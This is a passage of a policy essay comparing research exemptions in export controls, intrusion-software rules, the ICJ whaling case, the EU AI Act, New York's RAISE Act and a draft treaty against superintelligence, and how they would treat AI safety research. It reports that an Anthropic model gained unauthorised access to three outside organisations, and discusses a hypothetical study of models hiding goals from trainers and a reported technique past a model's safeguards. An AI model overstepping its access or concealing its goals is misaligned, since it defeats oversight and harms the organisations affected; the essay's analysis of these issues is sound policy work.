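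*Harvard Law Review* also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published information, because so many people already had access to Fable 5. This argument seems weaker, because if using a model does not reveal the underlying technology, selling access to millions of customers does not publish it either. The openness test was written for papers and programs, and it is unclear how it applies to a service that anyone can use but whose workings are secret.

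The order had no exemption for safety research. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but its British staff lost access like any other foreign customer. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic still built a fix before the controls ended, a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although the order barred its foreign staff from using the two models for most of that time.

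On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only, in a letter that Reddie quotes. The exemption covered a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. This was a simple actor test. A foreign academic studying the model's weaknesses was not exempt unless their employer was on the list, while someone at a listed company could use the model for any purpose that the company's agreement with Anthropic allowed.

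The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, help with testing them and a significant amount of compute for government research. Nobody wrote an exemption for research during the episode, so a similar order could cut off foreign safety researchers again.

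### Intrusion software and the defenders who objected

Computer security offers a closer precedent, because governments wrote an exemption for protective work after the people doing it complained. The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology to control, and each country then puts those lists into its own law. In December 2013 the group added tools for "intrusion software". Researchers and journalists had found that repressive governments were using European spyware against dissidents, and Britain wanted to control the trade.

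To count as intrusion software, software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that it would carry out outside instructions. The control covered the systems and programs that create, deliver or operate such software, and the technology for developing it. It did not cover the intrusion software itself, so a dissident with an infected phone could cross a border without breaking the law.

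The last of these caused most of the trouble. Suppose a researcher in Texas discovers that a malicious web page can take over a German company's browser, and proves it by writing a short program, called an exploit, that performs the attack. The company's engineers need to know exactly how the exploit works to repair the browser. But an explanation of how to get past the browser's defences could easily count as technology for developing intrusion software, so the researcher might need an export licence to report the flaw.

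The exclusion for published information made this worse. The researcher could avoid the licence by posting the exploit online, where criminals could use it before a fix existed. Privately warning the company would be much safer but would still require a licence. AI evaluators face the same difficulty when they want to report a dangerous capability but should not publicize it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed an American version of the control in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments, many from alarmed computer security defenders. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers in many countries discuss flaws with each other in emails, bug reports and code reviews. Because of the legal complications, Hewlett-Packard withdrew that year as a sponsor of a Tokyo hacking contest where researchers were to demonstrate flaws in phones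 for prize money.

The European Union had applied the control since the end of 2014 without an obvious collapse in the reporting of flaws, so some of these fears were probably exaggerated. Much depended on how sensibly each country's officials read the text. But a researcher deciding whether to send an email cannot be sure how officials will read it, and Hewlett-Packard's withdrawal shows that even a large company with good lawyers might prefer to stay away. The United States dropped its proposal and went back to the other members to renegotiate.

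### The carve-outs for reporting and repairing flaws

In December 2017 the Wassenaar members agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. The researcher in Texas could now explain the exploit to the German company without a licence.

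These definitions set requirements for both the purpose of a disclosure and its recipient. Selling an exploit to a broker who buys for a spy agency remains outside the carve-out, even if the seller claims to want the flaw fixed, because the broker is not responsible for fixing it. An inspector can check who received an email much more easily than why someone sent it. The members also added a note preserving each government's right to check compliance.

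The carve-outs don't cover all the work that defenders do, because they exempt information but not the controlled tools that a security company might use to test a client's network by attacking it. The United States addressed many of these cases with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which the Bureau issued in October 2021 and brought into force in March 2022. A company that meets the exception's conditions can export controlled security tools without applying for a licence.

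The exception has limits by destination, user and use. It is not available for heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea. It generally excludes government users in a longer list of countries, including China and Russia, with some allowances for Israel, Taiwan and Cyprus. Private users in China, Russia and other high-risk countries mostly cannot receive tools under it either, although there are exceptions for reporting flaws, responding to incidents and supplying certain users such as banks and hospitals. Wherever the customer is, the exporter cannot use the exception if it knows or has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a computer system without its owner's permission. (Federal policy on good-faith testing draws a similar line at harm.)

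Microsoft objected that companies would have to find out whether each foreign researcher they worked with was acting for a government, which could discourage useful cooperation. The Bureau kept the restriction, accepting some lost cooperation to keep hacking tools away from hostile governments. The exclusions for reporting and repair reduced that loss.

There seems to be no public study of whether exporters have abused the carve-outs. Exporters who rely on a carve-out do not apply for a licence, so governments have few records from which to count abuses. In the best-known spyware scandals, companies did not need to pretend that they were reporting security flaws. Italy had licensed the exports of Hacking Team, whose customers included repressive governments. In 2023, German prosecutors charged former managers of FinFisher with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence.

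The most relevant evidence comes from a Microsoft programme that gives other security companies early details of flaws so that they can protect their customers. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement after attack code leaked. In July 2025, after hackers attacked Microsoft's SharePoint software, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether the programme had leaked again. Microsoft later stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Public evidence does not establish that a leak caused the attacks.

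China's rule, in force since 2021, requires makers of network products to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours. If an American researcher reports a flaw to a Chinese company in good faith, the company must therefore pass the report to the Chinese government. The 2017 definitions control who receives the information first, but not what happens to it afterwards. An AI exemption for sharing dangerous test results with another company's safety team would have the same gap unless it restricted what that team could pass on to its government and to colleagues who train the company's next model.

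## Scientific whaling and how a court tested a research exemption

Exporters rarely have to defend their use of a research exemption in public, but Japan had to defend its use of one in a court case about whaling. The judges applied a purpose test without deciding what anyone's actual purpose was.

### The exemption in the whaling convention

Article VIII of the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, signed in 1946, lets a government license its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the number of whales and any other conditions it "thinks fit", and whaling that meets the article's terms is exempt from the rest of the treaty. The government must report its permits to the International Whaling Commission, where member states set catch limits. The Commission's Scientific Committee comments on proposed permits but cannot refuse them.

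The treaty also requires whalers to process the whales they kill for research "so far as practicable", and their government decides what happens to the proceeds. This avoids waste, but it also lets a research programme earn money by selling the meat from each whale.

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected, which kept the ban from applying to it, but withdrew the objection in 1986. The ban took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season. The next season, Japan started a research programme called JARPA, which killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales in 18 years.

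Its successor, JARPA II, began in 2005 with much higher targets. Each season it was to kill 850 minke whales (give or take 10%), 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The plan's four stated aims were to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition between whale species, track how whale populations were divided, and improve the method for managing minke whales.

Australia sued in 2010, arguing that this was commercial whaling in disguise, and New Zealand intervened. Australia quoted a Japanese official who said in 1983 that the government wanted "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan replied that the moratorium rested on a lack of data about whale numbers, so it made sense to start collecting data as soon as possible.

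### Reasonableness in relation to stated aims

In *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014), the International Court of Justice split the exemption into two questions. The first was whether Japan's whaling programme, JARPA II, involved scientific research. Australia wanted the court to require defined and achievable objectives, appropriate methods, peer review and no harm to whale stocks. The judges thought these criteria largely described *well-conceived* research, and they declined to offer their own definition. They found it enough that scientists were systematically collecting and analysing data.

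The harder question was whether Japan was killing the whales *for purposes of* that research. The court asked whether the programme's "design and implementation are reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". It did not judge the scientific importance of the four aims or ask whether JARPA II was the best way to pursue them.

This approach made motive mostly irrelevant. Governments often want several things, so an official's hope of keeping whalers employed would not disqualify the programme. But that hope could not justify killing more whales than was reasonable for the research. Japan could sell the meat, but it could not kill extra whales to fund the science. The court also expected Japan to explain the basis for its permits, which is sensible when one side designed the programme and holds most of the evidence.

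### How JARPA II did on each check

The judges first accepted that killing whales for research was not unreasonable in itself, because nobody can examine the stomach or internal organs of a living whale. But non-lethal methods such as satellite tagging and taking small tissue samples had improved a great deal, and JARPA II planned to kill roughly twice as many minke whales as JARPA. The court therefore expected some analysis of whether Japan could kill fewer whales and make more use of non-lethal methods. When a judge asked for it, Japan produced a one-page summary of a disagreement from 1997 and an unpublished 2007 paper about JARPA. The 2007 paper also called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of the research.

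Sample sizes took up the largest part of the analysis. Among other things, the researchers wanted to detect a fall in the proportion of mature female minke whales that were pregnant. A standard formula, which Australia did not dispute, gives the number of whales needed. The table shows some of the results if 90% are pregnant at the start.

| Rate of decline to detect | Whales per year in a 6-year study | Whales per year in a 12-year study |
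|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |

The planners chose to detect a decline of between 1% and 1.5% over six years, which required 663 to 1,617 whales. Detecting a 2% decline over 12 years would have required only 45. The judges objected that the planners hardly ever explained their choices in the plan, although these choices consistently led to a total of about 850. Australia believed that Japan had started with 850 and worked backwards, and the court thought the missing explanations supported this. The judges did not say whether six years or 12 was the better science.

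The targets for the other two species were too *low*. Japan's own scientists had calculated that they needed at least 131 fin whales and 131 humpbacks a year to detect a particular change in the age of sexual maturity, but the plan allowed 50 of each. Even Lars Walløe, the expert Japan called, said that the fin whale proposal was "not very well conceived". Most fin whales lived north of the research area, and the ships could only take the smaller ones. This weakened the case for the minke target too, because Japan justified increasing it by the need to study the ecosystem and competition between species, which required usable data on all three.

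The court next compared the planned catch with the actual catch. The whalers killed 853 minke whales in the first season but averaged about 450 a year overall, with 170 in 2010–11 and 103 in 2012–13. They killed 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks. Japan attributed the shortfall to a fire aboard its main ship and sabotage by anti-whaling activists. The court accepted that sabotage might have reduced some catches, but the minke catch had already dropped to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the incidents Japan cited.

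Japan hurt its case more with its other answer, that a smaller catch could still give useful results if the research went on longer or Japan accepted less accuracy. The judges reasonably asked why, in that case, Japan had needed 850 whales. Japan had also kept the same aims and targets year after year, despite missing the targets.

JARPA II had no end date, because Japan considered monitoring an ecosystem to be a continuing task. The court thought a "time frame with intermediary targets" would have been more appropriate. The start date looked worse, because Japan launched JARPA II in November 2005, before the Scientific Committee completed its final review of JARPA in December 2006. The whalers nearly doubled their maximum minke catch, from 440 to 853, before they could learn from that review.

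The scientific output was small for a programme that had killed about 3,600 minke whales. Japan cited only two peer-reviewed papers. Neither related to the programme's aims, and one used data from seven whales and the other from two. Japan also listed three symposium presentations and eight papers for the Scientific Committee, but six of those papers were reports on the voyages.

Finally, the court expected a study of the Antarctic ecosystem to involve more cooperation with other researchers. Japan's evidence of cooperation came from JARPA, not JARPA II. Walløe thought working with international programmes would be difficult for "personal and political reasons", since many scientists object to killing whales. This is a fair excuse, and the judges discussed cooperation only briefly.

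By 12 votes to 4, the court ruled that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them. It did not need to find that JARPA II was commercial whaling because, in its view, the treaty's bans covered all whaling outside the exemption except aboriginal subsistence hunting. A regulator applying the same logic to AI would have to prove only that a company's research did not justify what the company did, not that the company had lied about its research.

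### The dissenting judges

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada* (2014) argued that the court should have presumed Japan's good faith and made Australia prove that the programme was unreasonable. The treaty gives the licensing government the main say over how to do the research, and assigns scientific review to the Scientific Committee. Owada considered a court of law "not professionally qualified" to do that review. He would have asked only whether the programme was coherently reasoned and had the support of respectable scientists, even if they were a minority.

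The worry about expertise is serious, but the majority mostly avoided the problem by using Japan's own figures, and judges don't need training in marine biology to see that 50 is less than 131. A strong presumption of good faith would also let the government that wants to use the exemption decide almost entirely for itself whether it qualifies.

Yusuf (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Yusuf*, found it "paradoxical" to call JARPA II scientific research and then say that it was not for purposes of research. But a programme can include real research and still kill far more whales than the research needs. Yusuf's stronger objection is that the word "reasonable" does not appear in the exemption, so the judges were applying a standard that the member states had not written. A legislature drafting an AI exemption can avoid this dispute by putting the standard in the statute.

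According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the opinions, Judge Abraham thought that the phrase "for purposes of" requires a court to consider what a government is trying to achieve. He and Judge Bennouna also objected that the majority had treated a series of doubts as proof. Judge Keith, who voted with the majority, answered that Japan had to show only that its programme was *justifiable* on coherent scientific reasoning, not that it was justified. He found no such reasoning behind the sample sizes or the choice of lethal methods.

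### What Japan did next

Japan complied with the order and killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. It returned in December 2015 with a new research programme, NEWREP-A, which aimed to kill 333 minke whales a year for 12 years and did not target the other two species. An expert panel of the Commission had already concluded that the proposal did not demonstrate a need for lethal sampling, but Japan did some further analysis and went ahead. Two months before the hunt, Japan had also stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about living marine resources, which made a second lawsuit much harder.

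The new target was about 60% lower than the old one, but this time the whalers met it, so they killed more minke whales each year than in some of the later seasons of JARPA II. The judgment led Japan to write a more modest plan but did not end the research hunt.

Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019. It stopped hunting in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. An AI company cannot withdraw from a national law, though it might be able to move its training to another country.

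### The same checks on an alignment project

Suppose a law bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations but exempts runs "for purposes of safety research". A company wants to know whether AI models get better at hiding their goals from their trainers as they become more capable. It proposes to train a new frontier model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, save 100 copies at different stages, and test each one for concealed goals. It will then sell access to the finished model, and it says the revenue will pay for the research.

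This is clearly research, and it addresses a good question. The inspector has to decide whether the aim justifies such a large run.

The frontier-scale run corresponds to killing the whale, so the inspector should first ask what alternatives the company considered. It might instead study smaller models or an existing frontier model. A missing or one-page analysis of these alternatives would count heavily against the company, as it did against Japan. But the company may have a serious answer, such as that concealment appears only in the most capable models. To check that, the inspector would need to see unpublished experiments, and an outsider without access to them would have to trust the company.

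The check on sample size mostly fails, because alignment researchers have no agreed formula for how large a model must be to answer a question like this. Owada's objection is therefore stronger here than it was for whales. Even so, the inspector could look for contradictions in the company's own figures. If its pilot studies showed that identical small runs gave varying results, and that telling a trend from chance would take five runs, then one enormous run would be too small a sample, as the 50 fin whales were. The inspector should also ask why the company chose 5 × 10²⁶ operations and not 2 × 10²⁶. If the larger figure matches the company's next commercial model, the choice would look a lot like the decision to take 850 minke whales.

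An embedded auditor could use chip records and test results to compare the plan with what the company actually did. The most revealing difference would probably be in the safety tests. If the company completed the whole training run but tested only 12 of the 100 copies, and then said that 12 were enough, the auditor could ask whether it had needed the full run. This check requires both inside access and tamper-proof logs.

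Timing is the easiest thing to check, because the inspector only has to read the plan, which should give an end date and name the results that would make the company stop early. The inspector could also ask whether the company waited for the results of its smaller experiments before starting the large one.

Scientific output is much less useful because it comes too late. The court could review more than eight years of JARPA II, but a training run might take a few months, and the more capable model would exist before anyone had written a paper. A poor scientific record could still count against the company's next application. But the inspector would have to read internal reports as well as publications, since the company might have good reasons to keep dangerous findings secret.

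Cooperation deserves little weight for a similar reason. The inspector could easily check whether outside alignment researchers had studied the saved copies, but a company might refuse to share them for fear of theft or invite a few friendly academics for show.

Under the court's approach, neither a plan to sell the model nor an email from an executive interested mainly in the revenue would disqualify the project. The company would only have to justify the size of the run without relying on the revenue. A legislature could be stricter and forbid the company to sell the model or use it to build others. The whaling convention did almost the opposite by requiring whalers to process what they caught. If the company still wanted to use 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train the model under such a ban, the inspector would have much better evidence that it wanted the research.

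## Research exemptions in the EU AI Act and New York's RAISE Act

The European Union's AI Act also exempts research by its purpose, but it is stricter than the whaling convention because scientific research must be the *only* purpose. A second exemption covers nearly everything a developer does before its AI reaches users. Neither exemption depends on whether the research makes AI safer or more capable. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, exempts universities instead.

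### What the AI Act exempts

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models, and their output, if scientific research and development was the "sole purpose" for which the developer built them and put them into service. If a laboratory in Paris trained a small model to lie and used it only to study lie detection, that model would be exempt. The Act would still apply to a commercial chatbot that the laboratory used to analyse its results, because Recital 25, in the Act's preamble, keeps the rules in force for other AI systems used in research.

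Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The exemption requires no scientific purpose, so a company can rely on it while preparing a product. A developer puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, whether by others or by itself. A model goes on the market when the developer first supplies it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even for free.

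Article 2(8) therefore treats a training method that halves the cost of a frontier model the same way as a lie detector. This makes sense in a law about the harm that AI products do to people, but in a law limiting capabilities research, a similar clause would exempt most of the research the law was meant to stop.

Companies can probably use Article 2(6) too. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) points out that the article does not clearly exclude commercial research. The word "sole" rules out a model that a company also sells, but many companies run laboratories that publish ordinary science. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) cites commentators who accept that work at a unit such as Google Health could sometimes qualify.

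The EU AI Act does not define scientific research. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, an analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) looks for a definition in the EU's chemicals law. That law treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. It has a separate category for product-oriented research, such as improving a factory process. By analogy, Pistillo suggests that interpretability experiments would be scientific research, as would training a deliberately flawed model to study the flaw, while getting more work out of the same chips would be product-oriented.

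This comes closer to separating safety from capabilities, but it misclassifies some work in both directions. Pistillo also counts training that repairs vulnerabilities in current AI systems as product-oriented, although that is often safety work. A small university experiment on a faster replacement for attention could count as science, although it is capabilities research. Pistillo admits that scale is an unreliable guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and scientific. Purpose is also unreliable, because a general discovery may end up in the next commercial model. Still, a limit on capabilities research could use a threshold like the tonne and exempt experiments below a fixed amount of compute.

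### One model from experiment to product

Suppose the company with the honesty experiment works in Paris, and in January it trains and tests a new general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. Article 2(8) exempts this work, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The company would be just as free to train the model only to write better code.

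The company should still keep good records. If it later releases the model, and the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must assess and reduce that risk over the model's whole life. According to Pistillo, this duty covers development before release.

In March the company's engineers start using the model to design its successor, and the exemption may end at that point. Pistillo argues that a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system to its own staff. Under the preamble, a general-purpose model inside that system then counts as being on the market. Article 2(6) would not apply, because the engineers are building a product.

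Pistillo considers the question open, and the other side has a decent argument. The preamble also lifts the duties for a model used in purely internal processes, if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. But a model used to design the next commercial model may well be essential to a product. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that the Act does not cover a model kept in-house. This matters a lot for recursive self-improvement, which a company could pursue for months with a model that nobody outside the company has used.

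In June the company publishes a paper. This does not end the exemption, because a description of an experiment is neither a system nor a model. The company also uploads the model to Hugging Face so that other researchers can check the results. Wernick and Meding argue that uploading the model can void the exemption. Article 2(6) covers putting a model into service but not placing it on the market, and a free download can count as placing it on the market. Even a demonstration on a website might count as an AI system.

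An open-source licence would only partly help the company. The Act exempts developers of open general-purpose models from some documentation requirements, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. If the company licensed the model for scientific use only, to preserve its research status, the model would no longer count as open source.

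When the company sells access in November, research exemptions can no longer apply. From January to November, the model's legal position never depended on whether the honesty training had made it more capable.

### A firm that sells its research later

Yew and colleagues study what they call "avoision", in which a firm follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. In one of their scenarios, a firm moves commercial work into a research unit, hires scarce talent and takes out enough patents to discourage competitors. Once it can afford to comply with regulation, it gives up the exemption and sells the product. In another scenario, data or models from the research unit "leak" into commercial projects while managers deliberately avoid asking about it.

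Firms have some reason to try this. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by up to 17%. But their scenarios are hypothetical, and they acknowledge that little avoidance of the Act has been documented so far. They rely on precedents from elsewhere, including Japanese research whaling and American companies that unsuccessfully claimed patent law's exemption for experiments while trying to make money.

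The first scenario would not weaken the AI Act's protection of the public much, because the firm must still comply when it starts selling. Yew and colleagues object mainly that it would hurt competition and keep knowledge from others. The same manoeuvre would be much worse under a limit on capabilities research, because the firm would have built the more capable model before giving up its research status.

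Some scholars cited by Yew and colleagues think a firm that claims the exemption ought to publish its results. They argue that the EU promotes open science, so it would be unfair to benefit from a research exemption and keep the findings secret. One calls this an "ethical obligation", and "ethical" seems the right word because a court would have trouble finding a legal duty to publish in Article 2(6). The article does not mention publication, whereas American export law states its openness condition explicitly.

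A firm could also satisfy a duty to publish by publishing a method that only a company with similar chips and engineers could use. If Wernick and Meding are right, the duty could cover only the findings and not the model, because publishing the model would end the exemption that created the duty.

### The burden on universities

Wernick and Meding are more worried that the exemptions are too narrow. Suppose a university group builds a system that grades students' essays and publishes it online with a paper. The EU AI Act treats many educational uses of AI as high-risk. If the exemption ended on publication, the group might have to manage the system's risks throughout its life, document its data and design choices, and maintain its security. A company can hire people to do this, but a research group may have no money for it after the project ends.

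Academics cannot easily avoid the problem by keeping their work private. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, encourages researchers to publish their code and models, which others need to check the results. Wernick and Meding fear that university lawyers will tell researchers to publish less, even where the Act allows publication.

The best objection is that a university giving away a model is not engaged in "commercial activity". Under the EU's guide to product rules, this depends on how regularly someone supplies a product and with what intentions, and occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists don't count as commercial. Wernick and Meding reply that the AI Act also covers public authorities, so "commercial" must have a broad meaning. This is not very convincing, because the rule on putting systems into service already covers a public authority that uses its own AI system.

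They also concede that regulators are unlikely to prioritize universities and that the Act does not regulate many kinds of AI. The burden may therefore come mostly from uncertainty. They want the Commission to say when academics can publish, and they want universities to get the same concessions as small companies. They also insist that changes for academics should not help companies escape their duties, which is hard to ensure with a clause that does not distinguish between the two.

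### Guidance and enforcement up to late 2026

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the main changes as new deadlines and clearer rules on who supervises what. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that many duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. The essay-grading group therefore has more time, but the amendment doesn't make its exemption any clearer.

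*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission notice copied by EOC, records requests for clearer guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8), especially for pre-clinical research and product development. The Commission appears not to have published that guidance by early December 2026. Because medical research prompted much of the demand, the guidance may cover frontier models only briefly.

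A definition could come from data protection law instead. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, describes a proposal to define scientific research in the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law. The Commission's version would allow research to also have a commercial aim. Some members of the European Parliament want to confirm that building and testing AI can qualify, while others want to exclude it. Marina Kaljurand would confine research to autonomous work in the public interest. Axel Voss would define it "by its purpose, methodology and contribution to knowledge", whoever carries it out. Wyber expects the result to become a reference point for other EU laws. However, none of these versions would distinguish safety research from capabilities research.

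The break-in at Hugging Face has tested how far the exemption for work before release extends. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient. The Office asked Anthropic because one of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

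Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. An article on 虎嗅网 argues that the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out unreleased models under test. OpenAI could make this argument about its research prototype, and add that Article 2(8) exempts testing. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this means testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an escape does not fit that description well. If OpenAI's argument succeeded, the exemption would protect one of the most dangerous kinds of research a company can do, even when the danger is greatest.

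### New York's exemption for universities

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they engage in academic research.

The RAISE Act's exemption for universities depends mainly on who develops the model, but it covers only academic research. A university that trained a frontier model for a study would be exempt, but it would have a much weaker claim if it sold access to the model. The exemption has had little practical effect so far, because the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and no university is known to have trained one.

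The same clause would matter far more in a limit on capabilities research, and it would often protect the wrong work. H3, the faster alternative to attention, came largely from Stanford, so its designers could have continued. Anthropic's research on induction heads and the work of every other company safety team would have had to stop unless another exemption covered them.

An exemption for accredited universities would also leave out independent non-profits such as METR. METR has no obligations under the RAISE Act because it does not develop frontier models. Under a research ban with the same exemption, however, it might need permission to train a model to reveal dangerous abilities, while a university would not.

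An AI company could get around such a ban by funding a university laboratory and licensing its discoveries, because the New York exemption does not depend on who funds the research. The state could argue that the laboratory was doing product development, but the state would then have to define academic research, which an actor test is supposed to make unnecessary. A better clause would at least require the university to control the project and would prohibit the sponsor from using the resulting model commercially.

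California's SB 53 has no exemption for universities or for research in general. It also requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using frontier models internally. The closest thing to a research exemption is in the law's definition of "deploy". A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but giving a model to an outsider does not count as deployment if it is "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A company can therefore send an unreleased model to METR for safety tests, or to a contractor hired to make it better at programming, without having deployed it.

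## Proposed bans on research toward superintelligence

New York and California let companies continue capabilities research if they manage its risks, but some campaigners and lawmakers want to forbid much of it. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, would kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign it.

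The halt would end only after years of success in alignment research, yet the draft does not expressly exempt that research or safety research in general.

### The limits on training

Scher and colleagues would limit compute because inspectors can measure it. They would rather ban models based on what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. The table shows how quickly 10,000 Nvidia H100s, which are common AI chips, would reach each limit.

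| Training compute | Rule | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 17 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Inspectors must approve | Up to 2.8 hours |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve new models; further training of existing models is banned | Up to 28 hours |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 28 hours |

The treaty's limits are low. New York's RAISE Act starts at 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which the treaty would ban training. The limit on further training is stricter because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, and although a treaty cannot recall them, it can limit how much people improve them.

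A company that wanted to train a model between the lower and upper limits would have to give the treaty's technical body its code, data and compute estimate. An American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre would then have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the model and pause the training if the model developed worrying abilities.

These runs could use only methods on an approved list. The list would also help inspectors detect secret research, because an unfamiliar algorithm in the code would suggest that someone had been developing new ones. But a new alignment method would not be on the list. Its inventors could test it on small models without permission, but would have to persuade the technical body to add it to the list before using it on larger ones.

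If the company with the honesty experiment retrained an existing model on ten thousand H100s, it would need approval for any run longer than 17 minutes. It could not run the experiment for more than about three hours without special permission. Without that permission, its good intentions would not help much, because Article II assumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. This is roughly the opposite of the good faith that Judge Owada wanted to presume in the whaling case.

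### Restricted research

Limits on compute would gradually stop working if researchers kept finding ways to use less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The transformer alone reduced the compute needed about sevenfold. A new design could also come from experiments too small to require reporting. The designers of the H3 architecture, for example, began with very small models.

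Article VIII restricts research into training methods for general-purpose AI that would "significantly" increase capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed. It also restricts research into methods for spreading training across places that inspectors do not monitor, and into better AI chips and better ways to make them.

A research controls division would sort this work into two classes. Governments would monitor *controlled* research and let the division review it. They would have to stop *prohibited* research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Article VIII does not explain how the division should choose between the two classes, which matters to a safety team that could continue its work under monitoring but not under a ban.

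Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or robots for particular tasks, is "permitted and encouraged" if it does not advance general cognitive abilities. Most alignment research would have trouble qualifying because it studies general-purpose models. Research on how to stop a chatbot from lying, for example, would have less clear legal protection than drug discovery.

The division could also change all these restrictions, including at a researcher's request. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits on compute or the boundaries of restricted research immediately. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Some power like this seems necessary, since a discovery could suddenly make the old limits useless, but a safety team could have to stop a project that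 was legal the day before.

Mistakes about the boundary could have severe consequences. Article XII allows governments to respond to work aimed at superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. Violations of Article VIII can count as such work. A government worried about how its rivals would interpret an ambiguous alignment project might forbid it.

### What the other articles offer safety researchers

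Article IV comes closest to an exemption. It lets the technical body authorise carve-outs for "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its head considers safe. These carve-outs could permit training above 10²⁴ operations under supervision. Evaluators might use one to strengthen a model to find out how well it can hack, and the honesty experiment might qualify as a safe activity.

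However, the technical body does not have to grant any carve-outs, and either the United States or China could veto one. The carve-outs also apply only to the training limits. If evaluators invented a much better training method while trying to bring out a model's hacking ability, Article VIII could still restrict the method.

Some safety work would continue inside the treaty's institutions. Under Article VII, the technical body would lead research on monitoring chips. Article XIII would let the body's officials test new models trained within the limits, and Scher and colleagues expect them to watch for prompts that get much better results from old models. Neither article gives independent evaluators such as METR a right to do the same.

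Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers working near the boundary and provide a secure way to report and contain "inadvertent discoveries". This is a sensible provision for safety researchers, who may come across a capability gain by accident. But the article does not exempt people who report their own discoveries from punishment, so a frightened researcher might delete the results and tell nobody.

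The same article provides for embedded auditors in organisations whose projects are difficult to distinguish from restricted research. An alignment laboratory would be an obvious candidate. American and Chinese auditors could see from the laboratory's daily work whether a project matched its description, which would be more reliable than reading a proposal.

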